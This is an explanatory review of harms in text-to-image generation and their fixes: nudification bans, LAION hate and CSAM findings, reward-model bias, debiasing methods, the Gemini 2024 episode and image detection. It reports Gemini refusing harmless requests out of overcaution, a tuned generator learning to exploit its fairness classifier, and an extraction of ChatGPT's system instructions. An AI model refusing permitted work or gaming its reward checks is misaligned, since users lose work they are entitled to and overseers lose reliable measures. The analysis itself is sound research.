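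Since 2 December 2026, a new ban under the EU's AI Act has covered those apps too. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make CSAM. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. It is separate from the Act's duties to mark generated content, since a label would do little to help the person in the picture.

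Many of the images counted in January might still be legal under the ban. For adults, it allows partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, so it wouldn't cover a typical edit that put a woman in a bikini. The published totals don't separate bikinis from nudity, so they don't show how many of the three million images the ban would have covered. Researchers who want to check compliance will need to report the two separately.

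The law's preamble also says the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming for CSAM that checks compliance, if national law provides a defence for it.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

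One day is too soon to judge the ban, but some tools will remain hard to reach even with strong enforcement. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes legally responsible for the altered version. Regulators can act against a website that offers such a model, but they are unlikely to notice one running on somebody's own computer.

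## Tracing bias and toxic content to their source

Developers need to know which part of a harmful system is at fault before they can repair it, although regulators can act against the system without knowing. A skew towards male doctors could come from the training pictures, their captions, the tuning on human preferences, the text encoder or a prompt rewriter. To find the source, a tester changes one of these while keeping everything else the same, including the prompts and seeds, and measures the output again.

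Comparing finished models can't show where their biases come from. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) had five open models generate 100 images for each of ten professions. Qwen-Image drew East Asian people in 95 to 99% of its images for every profession except politicians, who were 98% White. SDXL drew White people in 76 to 95% of its images. Sufian and colleagues attribute such biases to the models' latent spaces (their internal representations of images), but they examined only the generated images. The models also differ in their training data, text encoders and tuning, any of which could explain the different results.

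Changing one stage at a time can also mislead when two stages share a fault. Suppose a rewriter adds "man" to 70% of requests for a doctor, and the image model draws men 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention gender:

| Rewriter | Image model | Men in the output |
|---|---|---|
| On | Skewed | 94% |
| Off | Skewed | 80% |
| On | Balanced | 85% |
| Off | Balanced | 50% |

Switching off the rewriter removes 14 points and balancing the model removes 9, but doing both removes 44. Each fault hides much of the effect of fixing the other, so a small reduction from changing one stage doesn't prove that the stage is harmless.

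### Hateful and sexual material in LAION

The best way to test the effect of training data would be to retrain the model on different data, but few researchers can afford to, so most inspect the data instead. They know most about the collections from LAION, a nonprofit that published billions of captions with links to the matching images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on these collections.

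In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the much larger English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A text classifier scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and they flagged a caption if any score exceeded 0.5. The flagged share was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en.

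That is an increase of 15%. The paper's more cautious figure of 12% comes from comparing the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. Chance can't explain the difference in samples this large, but the collections differ in more than size. LAION had also relaxed its rule for how closely a caption must match its image, and it may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web. Birhane and colleagues raise both possibilities, yet conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. Comparing only captions that pass the stricter rule would help to separate the effect of size from that of filtering.

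The classifier also labels a broad range of text as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. Some readers would call that headline hateful, but it is very different from the captions about sexual violence against women that the researchers also found.

Some of those violent captions accompanied inoffensive pictures, so LAION's filter for sexual content, which checks only images, couldn't catch them. Of the images that passed this filter, 0.24% had captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness, compared with 6.25% of those it flagged. These figures describe only the dataset, so they don't show whether a model trained on the larger collection generates more hateful pictures.

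LAION (2024) later used the same filter to remove most of the not-safe-for-work images from the full collection. It dropped 176 million of 5.8 billion entries, or about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how much sexual material the collection held.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material without anyone having to look at it. The main method compares each image's hash, a kind of fingerprint, with the hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations have catalogued. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can match after small changes like resizing. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images with embeddings close to those of known material, which turned up new candidates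 for outside organisations to check.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that a search of a LAION dataset found 3,226 images of suspected child sexual abuse. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, about one in every six million entries. LAION withdrew the dataset that December.

In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had compared its stored hashes with 16.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It also removed tens of millions of other entries, so nobody can find the illegal images by comparing the old and new versions.

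LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound on links to known abuse images, since many of the links are probably dead. It also says the count refutes claims that there were many thousands. But matching can find only images that somebody has catalogued, and LAION used exact hashes, which miss altered copies. Thiel had already counted more suspected images than that.

How these images affected any model is less clear. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the models were trained directly on such material. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Unless the company shows what its filter removed, outsiders can't tell how many abuse images Stable Diffusion learned from.

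In a report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel writes that the images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Thiel adds that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. Removing the known images therefore wouldn't stop a model from making new ones. Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it, and Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

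Datasets used to build nudity detectors can also contain abusive images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build these detectors.

Outsiders could run these checks because LAION published its data. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Midjourney as another user of LAION, but much less is known about most closed models. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues complained that Google's papers on its Imagen and Parti models left out critical details of the training data. OpenAI's list of sources for Images 2.5 is too general for outsiders to check individual pictures.

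### The amplification paradox

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) shows that when a model's output is more skewed than its training data, much of the difference can come from how the two are compared rather than from the model.

The researchers studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled 500 training images whose captions named the job. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in each set, then subtracted the training figure from the generated one. The difference for engineers is the 15-point gap that Smith and colleagues cite. The average difference across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

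People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data and only 30% of the male ones. Suppose 100 training pictures show 20 female and 80 male mechanics. At those rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't mention gender, so women are only about 10% of the mechanics in that group. A model that learned perfectly from those pictures would draw 10% women for "a mechanic", and an auditor who compared that with the 20% in all 100 pictures would report that the model had amplified the bias by ten percentage points.

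The engineers fit this pattern. Women were 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest, which is exactly their share of the generated images. Across all the occupations, the measured amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Training captions used in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the job | Audit prompts | 12.57 points |
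| Those without gender words | Audit prompts | 8.66 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Audit prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | Audit prompts | 4.35 points |
| Any that name the job | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| Those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 largely measures how well the model follows instructions, because more than half the captions state the person's gender and the model followed those captions 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a fairer estimate of how much skew the model adds when the wording matches. It is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

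With ordinary audit prompts, about a third of the apparent amplification remains after matching. The amplification also depends heavily on the prompt's wording, at 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues can't say how much of the remainder comes from the text encoder, because its training data isn't public. They also left out occupations where the skew changed direction, however large the shift. For example, a job wouldn't count if women were 55% of its training pictures and 20% of its generated ones.

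According to the paper, then, Stable Diffusion's training process adds much less skew than it first appeared to, but the images are still skewed. The prompt "an engineer" still produces a woman only about one time in ten, and the finding doesn't narrow the gap between the images and the workforce. Because people usually leave gender out of their prompts, developers can foresee the mismatch between prompts and training captions. They could reduce it by rewriting the captions, whereas a developer who attributed the full 12.57 points to the generator might look for a fault there instead.

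The shortness of audit prompts can't explain the skew away either, because the strongest skews persisted when Kolli and colleagues added settings to their prompts. When the setting was unrelated to the job, a few visual features dominated the images slightly more, by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't compare the images with training data, so their results are evidence that the skew persists but don't show whether the models amplify it.

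### What reward models favour

A reward model produces the scores that guide preference tuning. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, researchers from Princeton and Harvard tested what these scores encourage. They kept three image generators fixed and repeatedly adjusted only the starting noise to raise the image's score.

In one test with harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", raising the score from a reward model called PickScore increased the share of images classed as not safe for work by 19 points for women and 7 for men. Leu and colleagues found that such classifiers wrongly flag women more often, so the gap could partly be measurement error. But the proportion of visible skin, measured separately in the same test, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

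For race, the researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from only the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the reward model's score while keeping the same prompt. Of the people who didn't look White at the start, 89.2% looked White at the end with a reward model called HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward, and 36.2% with CLIP. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

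The researchers also ran the process in reverse, lowering the score, and the people mostly stayed non-White. That is hard to explain unless the scores themselves favour White faces. Because the researchers had picked unusual starting noise, any disturbance might have returned the picture to the generator's usual White doctor, but then lowering the score should have done so too.

Direct scoring of closely matched pictures supports this. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to favour whichever gender holds more of those jobs in the United States, but they scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs.

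The experiment shows how the reward model's scores change the images, but not how much tuning would change them, because tuning alters the image model's weights rather than its starting noise. A direct test would tune two copies of the same image model, one with the reward model and one without, then run both on the same prompts and seeds. Commercial developers may also use reward models other than the public ones in this study.

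The source of the reward models' own bias is still unclear. It could come from the people who chose between images, the prompts they wrote or the images they were shown. The paper also cites earlier work that found child abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the preference data used to train PickScore, so toxic images can enter at this stage too.

### System prompts and rewriters

In some newer models, a language model first reads the user's request, following a system prompt (a standing instruction on how to interpret and enrich requests). In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park and colleagues found more demographic skew in four such models than in four with simpler text encoders. The two groups also differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't show that the language model causes the extra skew.

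Removing the system prompt from the same model is a much better test. Without it, the embeddings for neutral job prompts had weaker links to gender, and the text decoded from them contained far fewer gendered words. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the text and the images each leaned 75% towards men but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on gender about 63% of the time.

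Removing the system prompt barely changed the images themselves. On a scale where 0 is an even mix and 1 is the greatest possible skew, the average fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, though SANA1.5's gender skew rose slightly. Park and colleagues describe system prompts as a pathway for bias, and the embeddings support that, but almost all the skew in these two models remains without the system prompt.

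Writing a new system prompt for each request, with instructions to avoid stereotypes, lowered the averages further, to 0.844 and 0.790. The system prompt is therefore a useful place to intervene, but the bias didn't necessarily begin there, because an instruction can counteract a skew that the image model learned from its data.

Rewriters that produce ordinary text are easier to investigate. An auditor can count how often the rewritten prompts mention gender, then send the original and rewritten prompts to the image model with the same seeds. If the auditor can't switch rewriting off, they can only compare images whose rewritten prompts state a gender with images whose rewritten prompts don't. This comparison is weaker evidence because the rewriter may add gender more often for some jobs than for others.

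### Inside the generator

Researchers who have a model's weights can apply the same method to its individual parts. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which process an image through a long series of layers.

They began with two prompts that name the same job but a different gender or race, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and generated an image from each with the same seed. They then generated the male doctor again, but replaced the output of one layer with the output that layer had produced for the female doctor. They made this swap only in the early part of the process and only in the data representing the image, leaving the text alone. If the new picture looked much more like the female doctor, that layer must carry information that separates the two. They repeated this for every layer and scored each one:

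layer's score = 1 − perceptual distance between the new picture and the female doctor

In FLUX.1-dev, four layers (2, 18, 26 and 54) had much more influence than the rest. The difference was less sharp in Stable Diffusion 3, where Chen and colleagues picked six layers. They also measured which parts of the image drew on which words. The earliest of the influential layers mainly set the layout, a middle one (18 in FLUX.1-dev and 3 in Stable Diffusion 3) drew most strongly on the gender or race word, and late ones spread the result across the picture.

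This locates where the word "female" affects the model's output, but the model may produce a man by default through a different part when the prompt says only "a doctor". The score compares whole images, so a layer that controls pose or background could score highly even if it has little effect on gender. Running a gender classifier on the swapped images would be a more direct test.

Chen and colleagues examined neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 3, where the text and image data influence each other at every layer. Early in the process, the representation of a plain job title moved towards that of the stereotyped version, such as "male" plus the job, and stayed there. They interpret this as a loop in which the emerging picture of a man makes the text representation more masculine, which reinforces the picture. If they are right, even a perfectly neutral text encoder wouldn't be enough to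 produce balanced images.

Each layer handles many concepts at once. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) look for smaller units. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculate which features most affect whether a classifier labels the image as, for example, male or female, and turn those features up or down during generation. If the gender mix changes while the rest of the picture stays much the same, the features probably help control gender.

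Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations. Outside researchers can use them on open models, but only the companies themselves can use them on the closed models behind products like ChatGPT.

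## Reducing bias and toxic content, and checking the fix

A developer who has found the source of a fault can fix it there or compensate for it later. If a model learned a skew from its training pictures, the developer could change the data, train the model further, adjust the image as it forms, or add a few words to the prompt. Later fixes are usually cheaper, but people who download the model don't get a fix made to the prompt.

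### Filtering and rebalancing the training data

The obvious way to stop a model from drawing sexual and violent pictures is to remove such pictures from its training data. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 in 2022 and reported an unexpected side effect. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind of picture, then had people label the images that were hardest to classify. It set the filters to miss as few of these pictures as possible, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

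To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated almost only men, whereas the unfiltered copy generated more men than women but by a smaller margin. OpenAI suggested that the data might show women in sexualised pictures more often, and that its classifiers might themselves be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

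Filtering also cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. This shift is small compared with the change in the CEO pictures, so the filters probably removed women from some kinds of picture much more than from others, or the model exaggerated the difference.

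OpenAI corrected the imbalance without putting any pictures back. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, then gave each remaining picture a weight:

weight = probability of "full" / probability of "filtered"

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it affects training as if it appeared four times. The filters had made such pictures scarce. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. A filtered model that OpenAI fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

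OpenAI's account confirms that filtering made the images more male and that reweighting largely reversed this. But reweighting restored only the original skew, in which most images of CEOs showed men. It also made the model rely more on the remaining pictures of women, which can't replace the variety that filtering removed.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) further train an already trained model to produce a chosen mix of people in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. Suppose the target is half women and a batch of ten doctors contains eight men. A classifier estimates the gender of each face, and the software finds the smallest set of changes needed to meet the target, which here is changing about three of the men to women, starting with those the classifier is least sure about. Training then adjusts the model so that the same starting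 noise produces the changed faces, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or making faces unrealistic.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. In the table below, zero means equal shares. A set with only one group would score 1 for gender and 0.5 for race, which has four groups here.

| Version of the model | Gender gap | Race gap | People aged about 40 or over |
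|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | Not reported |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | Not reported |
| Tuned for gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Tuned for gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 25% |

Tuning for race alone widened the gender gap, and tuning for both race and gender made older people rarer. Adding a target of 25% for older people solved that problem, but the researchers could do this only because they had measured age.

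The fix also worked less well on prompts unlike those in training. On a more varied set of 40 prompts from web captions, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher reading, the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the text encoder, or a short learned prefix to the prompt, rather than the image generator. Tuning the generator sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other, which means the model had partly learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

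Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce images that earn a high reward. The software generates a group of images for a prompt, counts the people in each category, and calculates a reward:

reward = log(number of images outside the category / number in it)

In a group with eight men and two women, each man earns log(2/8), or about −1.4, and each woman earns +1.4. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers compared this method with others on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their fairness score, where 1 is best, combines results for neutral prompts with results for the most skewed of their loaded prompts, such as "a professional person".

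| Fix | Fairness | Visual appeal | Image-quality error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 5.79 | 143 |
| More training on labelled portraits | 0.62 | 5.34 | 140 |
| Editing selected weights (UCE) | 0.58 | 5.78 | 137 |
| Guiding the image as it forms (Balancing Act) | 0.58 | 5.79 | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.68 | 5.76 | 135 |

Reinforcement learning achieved the highest fairness score with little loss of quality, while training on more portraits made the pictures less attractive. But *HoloFair* uses the same classifiers to reward the model and to test it, so the score would also rise if the model learned to produce images that the classifiers mislabel. Reward and fairness would rise together during training in either case, so the researchers' observation that they did doesn't settle the question. Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for their tests, which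 makes their result more convincing.

### Removing a concept from the model

Developers can also try to remove a concept, such as nudity, from a finished model. Some methods change the model's weights so that it treats the concept's name like an empty prompt. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one test, the researchers removed ten concepts, one at a time, and prompted the model for the concept, its synonyms and similar things. After removing "cat", for example, they prompted it for cats, kittens and tigers. They then used CLIP to check whether each image matched its prompt.

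| Method | Removed concept still appears | Synonyms still appear | Similar things still appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| UCE | 42% | 68% | 83% |
| ESD | 25% | 51% | 66% |
| MACE | 16% | 38% | 66% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9% | 39% | 64% |
| Receler | 8% | 20% | 65% |

When UCE was used to remove cats, the model still drew many of them, but its tigers were barely affected. The other four methods removed more cats but also reduced the model's success with similar animals by about a fifth. The damage was worse for close relatives, such as guppies and koi when the researchers removed goldfish. Receler's success rate on such prompts was 37%, compared with 92% for the original model. Removing nudity could similarly damage closely related images, such as classical sculpture and diagrams of how to check a breast for lumps.

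*CE-SDWV* (2025) represents sexual content as a set of directions in the prompt's embedding and lets the developer choose how many to delete. It reports that a nudity detector flagged fewer images with each increase in that number, but that image quality fell noticeably once it reached seven.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that removed concepts can return after later changes to a model, sometimes in response to unrelated prompts. A successful test therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept for good.

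### Steering the text or the image

Steering changes the model's internal calculations during generation without changing its weights. *FairImagen* (2025) adjusts the prompt's embedding to suppress demographic information, so that "doctor" is less associated with men. It reports that its advantage over other methods was much larger than the variation between ten random seeds.

Chen and colleagues retested it against their own method, *FairFlow*, which steers the image. They use pairs of prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" to learn a direction for each of the influential layers they had identified. During roughly the first third of generation, the software adds that direction to the image data and rescales the result to its original size, which helps preserve quality. The developer controls the final mix by choosing how often to apply each direction.

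The table below shows their average results for gender, race and the two combined. A fairness score of 1 means that all groups appear equally often, and 0 means that only one group appears.

| Method | What it changes | Fairness, FLUX.1-dev | Fairness, Stable Diffusion 3 | Image quality, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Fair Diffusion | Prompt | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
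| Weak Guidance | Text embedding | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| FairImagen | Text embedding | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| BiasNeuron | Model weights | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| FairFlow | Image | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

FairFlow did best overall, but a large skew remained. For gender alone, it raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.08 to 0.60, equivalent to a shift from a 96:4 split to 70:30. Fair Diffusion made Stable Diffusion 3's images much worse but didn't reduce the quality score on FLUX.1-dev, so a developer can't assume that a fix will have the same side effects on another model. Chen and colleagues designed the winning method in their own comparison, as did Shen and colleagues and the *HoloFair* researchers in theirs. An independent test would be better evidence, since researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the others.

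Some fixes increase the bias they should reduce. When Shen and colleagues tested debiasVL, an earlier method that removes gender directions from the text embedding, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.98, which means almost every prompt produced images of a single gender. The method in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) made images of nurses and firefighters more balanced, but it overcorrected images of CEOs, leaving them as skewed as before in the opposite direction.

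Stronger steering often lowers image quality, though the amount depends on the attribute. *Debias Anything* (2026) compares a quality setting with a fairness setting on a face generator. For gender, the fairness setting cut the distance from the target from 0.057 to 0.008 with no loss of quality. For eyeglasses, it cut the distance from 0.183 to 0.065, but the image-quality error rose from 45 to 60.

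Average image quality can hide worse images for one group. *LightFair* (2025) found that some existing methods evened out how often groups appeared but widened the gap in image quality between them. A user might then see more women doctors but get worse pictures of them.

### Rewriting the prompt

A company can tell its prompt rewriter to add "woman" to half the requests for a doctor. This needs no access to the model's weights, and the company can change the instruction at any time. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that OpenAI introduced a similar intervention in July 2022 for DALL·E 2 requests that described people without giving their race or gender. In December 2023, a researcher extracted instructions from ChatGPT that told it to specify people's ancestry and give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". A month later, the instructions no longer included this rule.

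Gentler wording has less effect. A sentence saying that anyone can do the job regardless of gender reduced the gender gap only from 0.67 to 0.56 in Shen and colleagues' test. Software that rewrites prompts also has to recognise which stereotype a prompt evokes. In Dai and colleagues' test, the best gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.9 when the software had to look up the stereotype.

Rewriting prompts can also override what the user wanted. Popular AI describes a developer who asked for a girl called Kate cooking with friends and got a rewritten prompt that assigned an ethnicity to each child. It also cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. The study measured the effect of rewriting in general and did not isolate the effect of diversity instructions.

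Historical prompts are a particular problem because making an image more diverse can make it less accurate. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 records of who took part in historical events. Two volunteers checked a sample and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then scored whether each image correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. DALL·E 3 was right 64.9% of the time with the original prompts and 56.6% of the time when the prompts asked for people "from diverse racial groups".

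The researchers then had a language model consult Wikipedia and add the relevant facts to the diversity prompt. Accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than without any diversity instruction. A rewriter can thus account for historical context, but it needs an extra search. The study's gender results are less reliable because one row of four figures is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, probably a copying error.

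### Gemini in February 2024

Google made this kind of mistake with its Gemini chatbot. At the start of February 2024, it added image generation, including images of people, using its Imagen 2 model. On 21 February, users began pointing out that Gemini showed America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Gizmodo's *Google Pauses Gemini’s Image Generator After It Was Accused of Being Racist* describes other viral images, including Black Nazi soldiers and a Black medieval British king.

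Some complaints were about prompts with no historical setting. Quartz reported that a former Google employee shared Gemini's pictures of "an Australian woman" and "a German woman" and said it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Another user had repeatedly failed to get a picture of a white man, according to GB News' *Google suspends 'woke' Gemini AI image creator after generating 1940s Asian Nazis*. In his case Gemini failed to follow an explicit request, which is a different problem from choosing an unexpected default.

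Google initially defended showing a wide range of people as "generally a good thing", but said Gemini was "missing the mark here", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Pause Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People*. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating people.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, describing two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Gemini should have followed prompts such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with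 a dog". He doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell from the post whether the first fault lay in a rewriter, the image model or both.

Some critics saw the errors as a political choice. Elon Musk and others called Google "woke", and one user described Gemini as "DEI-powered", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics said Google's culture had a "pro-diversity bias". The images that spread support their case, because they showed women and people of colour in place of white men.

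Others saw a tuning error. Android Central's *Gemini’s fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* attributes the fiasco to excessive tuning for diversity, and argues that a deliberate agenda is very unlikely because Google exists to make money and controversy doesn't help. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* quotes a user who supported showing diversity but thought Google's approach lacked nuance and felt "bolted on".

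Google deliberately chose to show a range of people, a value judgement that critics can reasonably dispute, but there is no good evidence that it wanted to draw Black Nazis. Wan and colleagues later produced similar errors in DALL·E 3 by adding a short phrase to the prompt, so a general instruction to show diversity could explain the historical images without any further political aim. The second fault, excessive caution, is a more likely explanation for the failure to draw a white man on request.

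Gemini began generating images of people again about six months later, in August 2024, with a new model, Imagen 3. Google offered the feature first to paying users, in English, according to *New in Gemini*. Quartz quoted a Google product director as saying that the company had improved its test sets, carried out red-teaming and set clear product principles. The new version didn't support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, according to NBC Los Angeles.

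### Checking the fix

An auditor should run the same prompts before and after a fix, and measure more than the fault it was meant to correct. A filter for sexual images needs a test for gender skew, and a fix for gender needs tests for race, age and toxic output. The auditor should also use a different classifier from the one that trained the fix, and have people check some of its labels. For the English health service that wants pictures of GPs giving flu jabs, the checks could look like this:

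| Check | What to run | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts | Jobs, scenes and styles that the developer didn't use to build the fix | The old skew remains, or a new one replaces it |
| Explicit prompts in both directions | "A woman GP" and "a man GP", and similar pairs for other attributes | Either request succeeds less often than before |
| Historical prompts | Events with good records of who took part | The images show groups that weren't there, or omit groups that were |
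| Image quality by group | Separate ratings of faces, hands and match to the prompt for each group | Pictures of one group get worse |
| Refusals | Allowed prompts that differ only in the group they name | The system refuses more often, or refuses one group more than another |
| Later updates | The full set again | A fault returns, or a new one appears |

Some of the historical prompts should involve women or minorities, such as the Tuskegee Airmen, Black American pilots of the Second World War. Otherwise a system that drew only white men could pass.

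Image quality affects the mix of people that users end up with. Suppose the fix raises women to 58 of every 100 generated GPs, close to their real share of 57.7%. If 60% of the pictures of women and 95% of the pictures of men are good enough to print, about 35 pictures of women and 40 of men will be usable. Women will then make up only 47% of the usable pictures, even though their share of the generated pictures is almost exactly right.

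The auditor should repeat the checks whenever the company changes the model, rewriter or filters, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. Small samples will miss moderate changes. The auditor needs nearly 400 images of GPs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 50% to 40%.

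## Telling generated images from photographs

A system that passes every test for bias and toxic output can still produce a convincing picture of something that never happened. A newspaper editor who receives a picture of a doctor at work in a bombed hospital ward, for example, has to decide whether it is a photograph. The editor can examine the picture by eye or run it through a detector, a classifier that estimates from the pixels whether an AI model generated it. Neither method is accurate enough to settle the question alone.

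### How often people are right

The largest study so far is *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). About 50,000 people made nearly 750,000 judgements of real photographs and images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. They correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99% for generated ones and from 28% to 92% for photographs.

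People did worse in a Microsoft quiz, where their answers were right 62% of the time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that some 12,500 players made in August 2024. The generated images came from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6, Stable Diffusion 3 and several other generators. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The published counts imply that they called about 41% of the photographs fake. The three images they misjudged most often were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's blades.

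Images from newer models seem to be harder to spot. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that American adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, and those from models released since 2025 54% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) also found 54% accuracy among 165 people who judged deliberately difficult Midjourney images and photographs.

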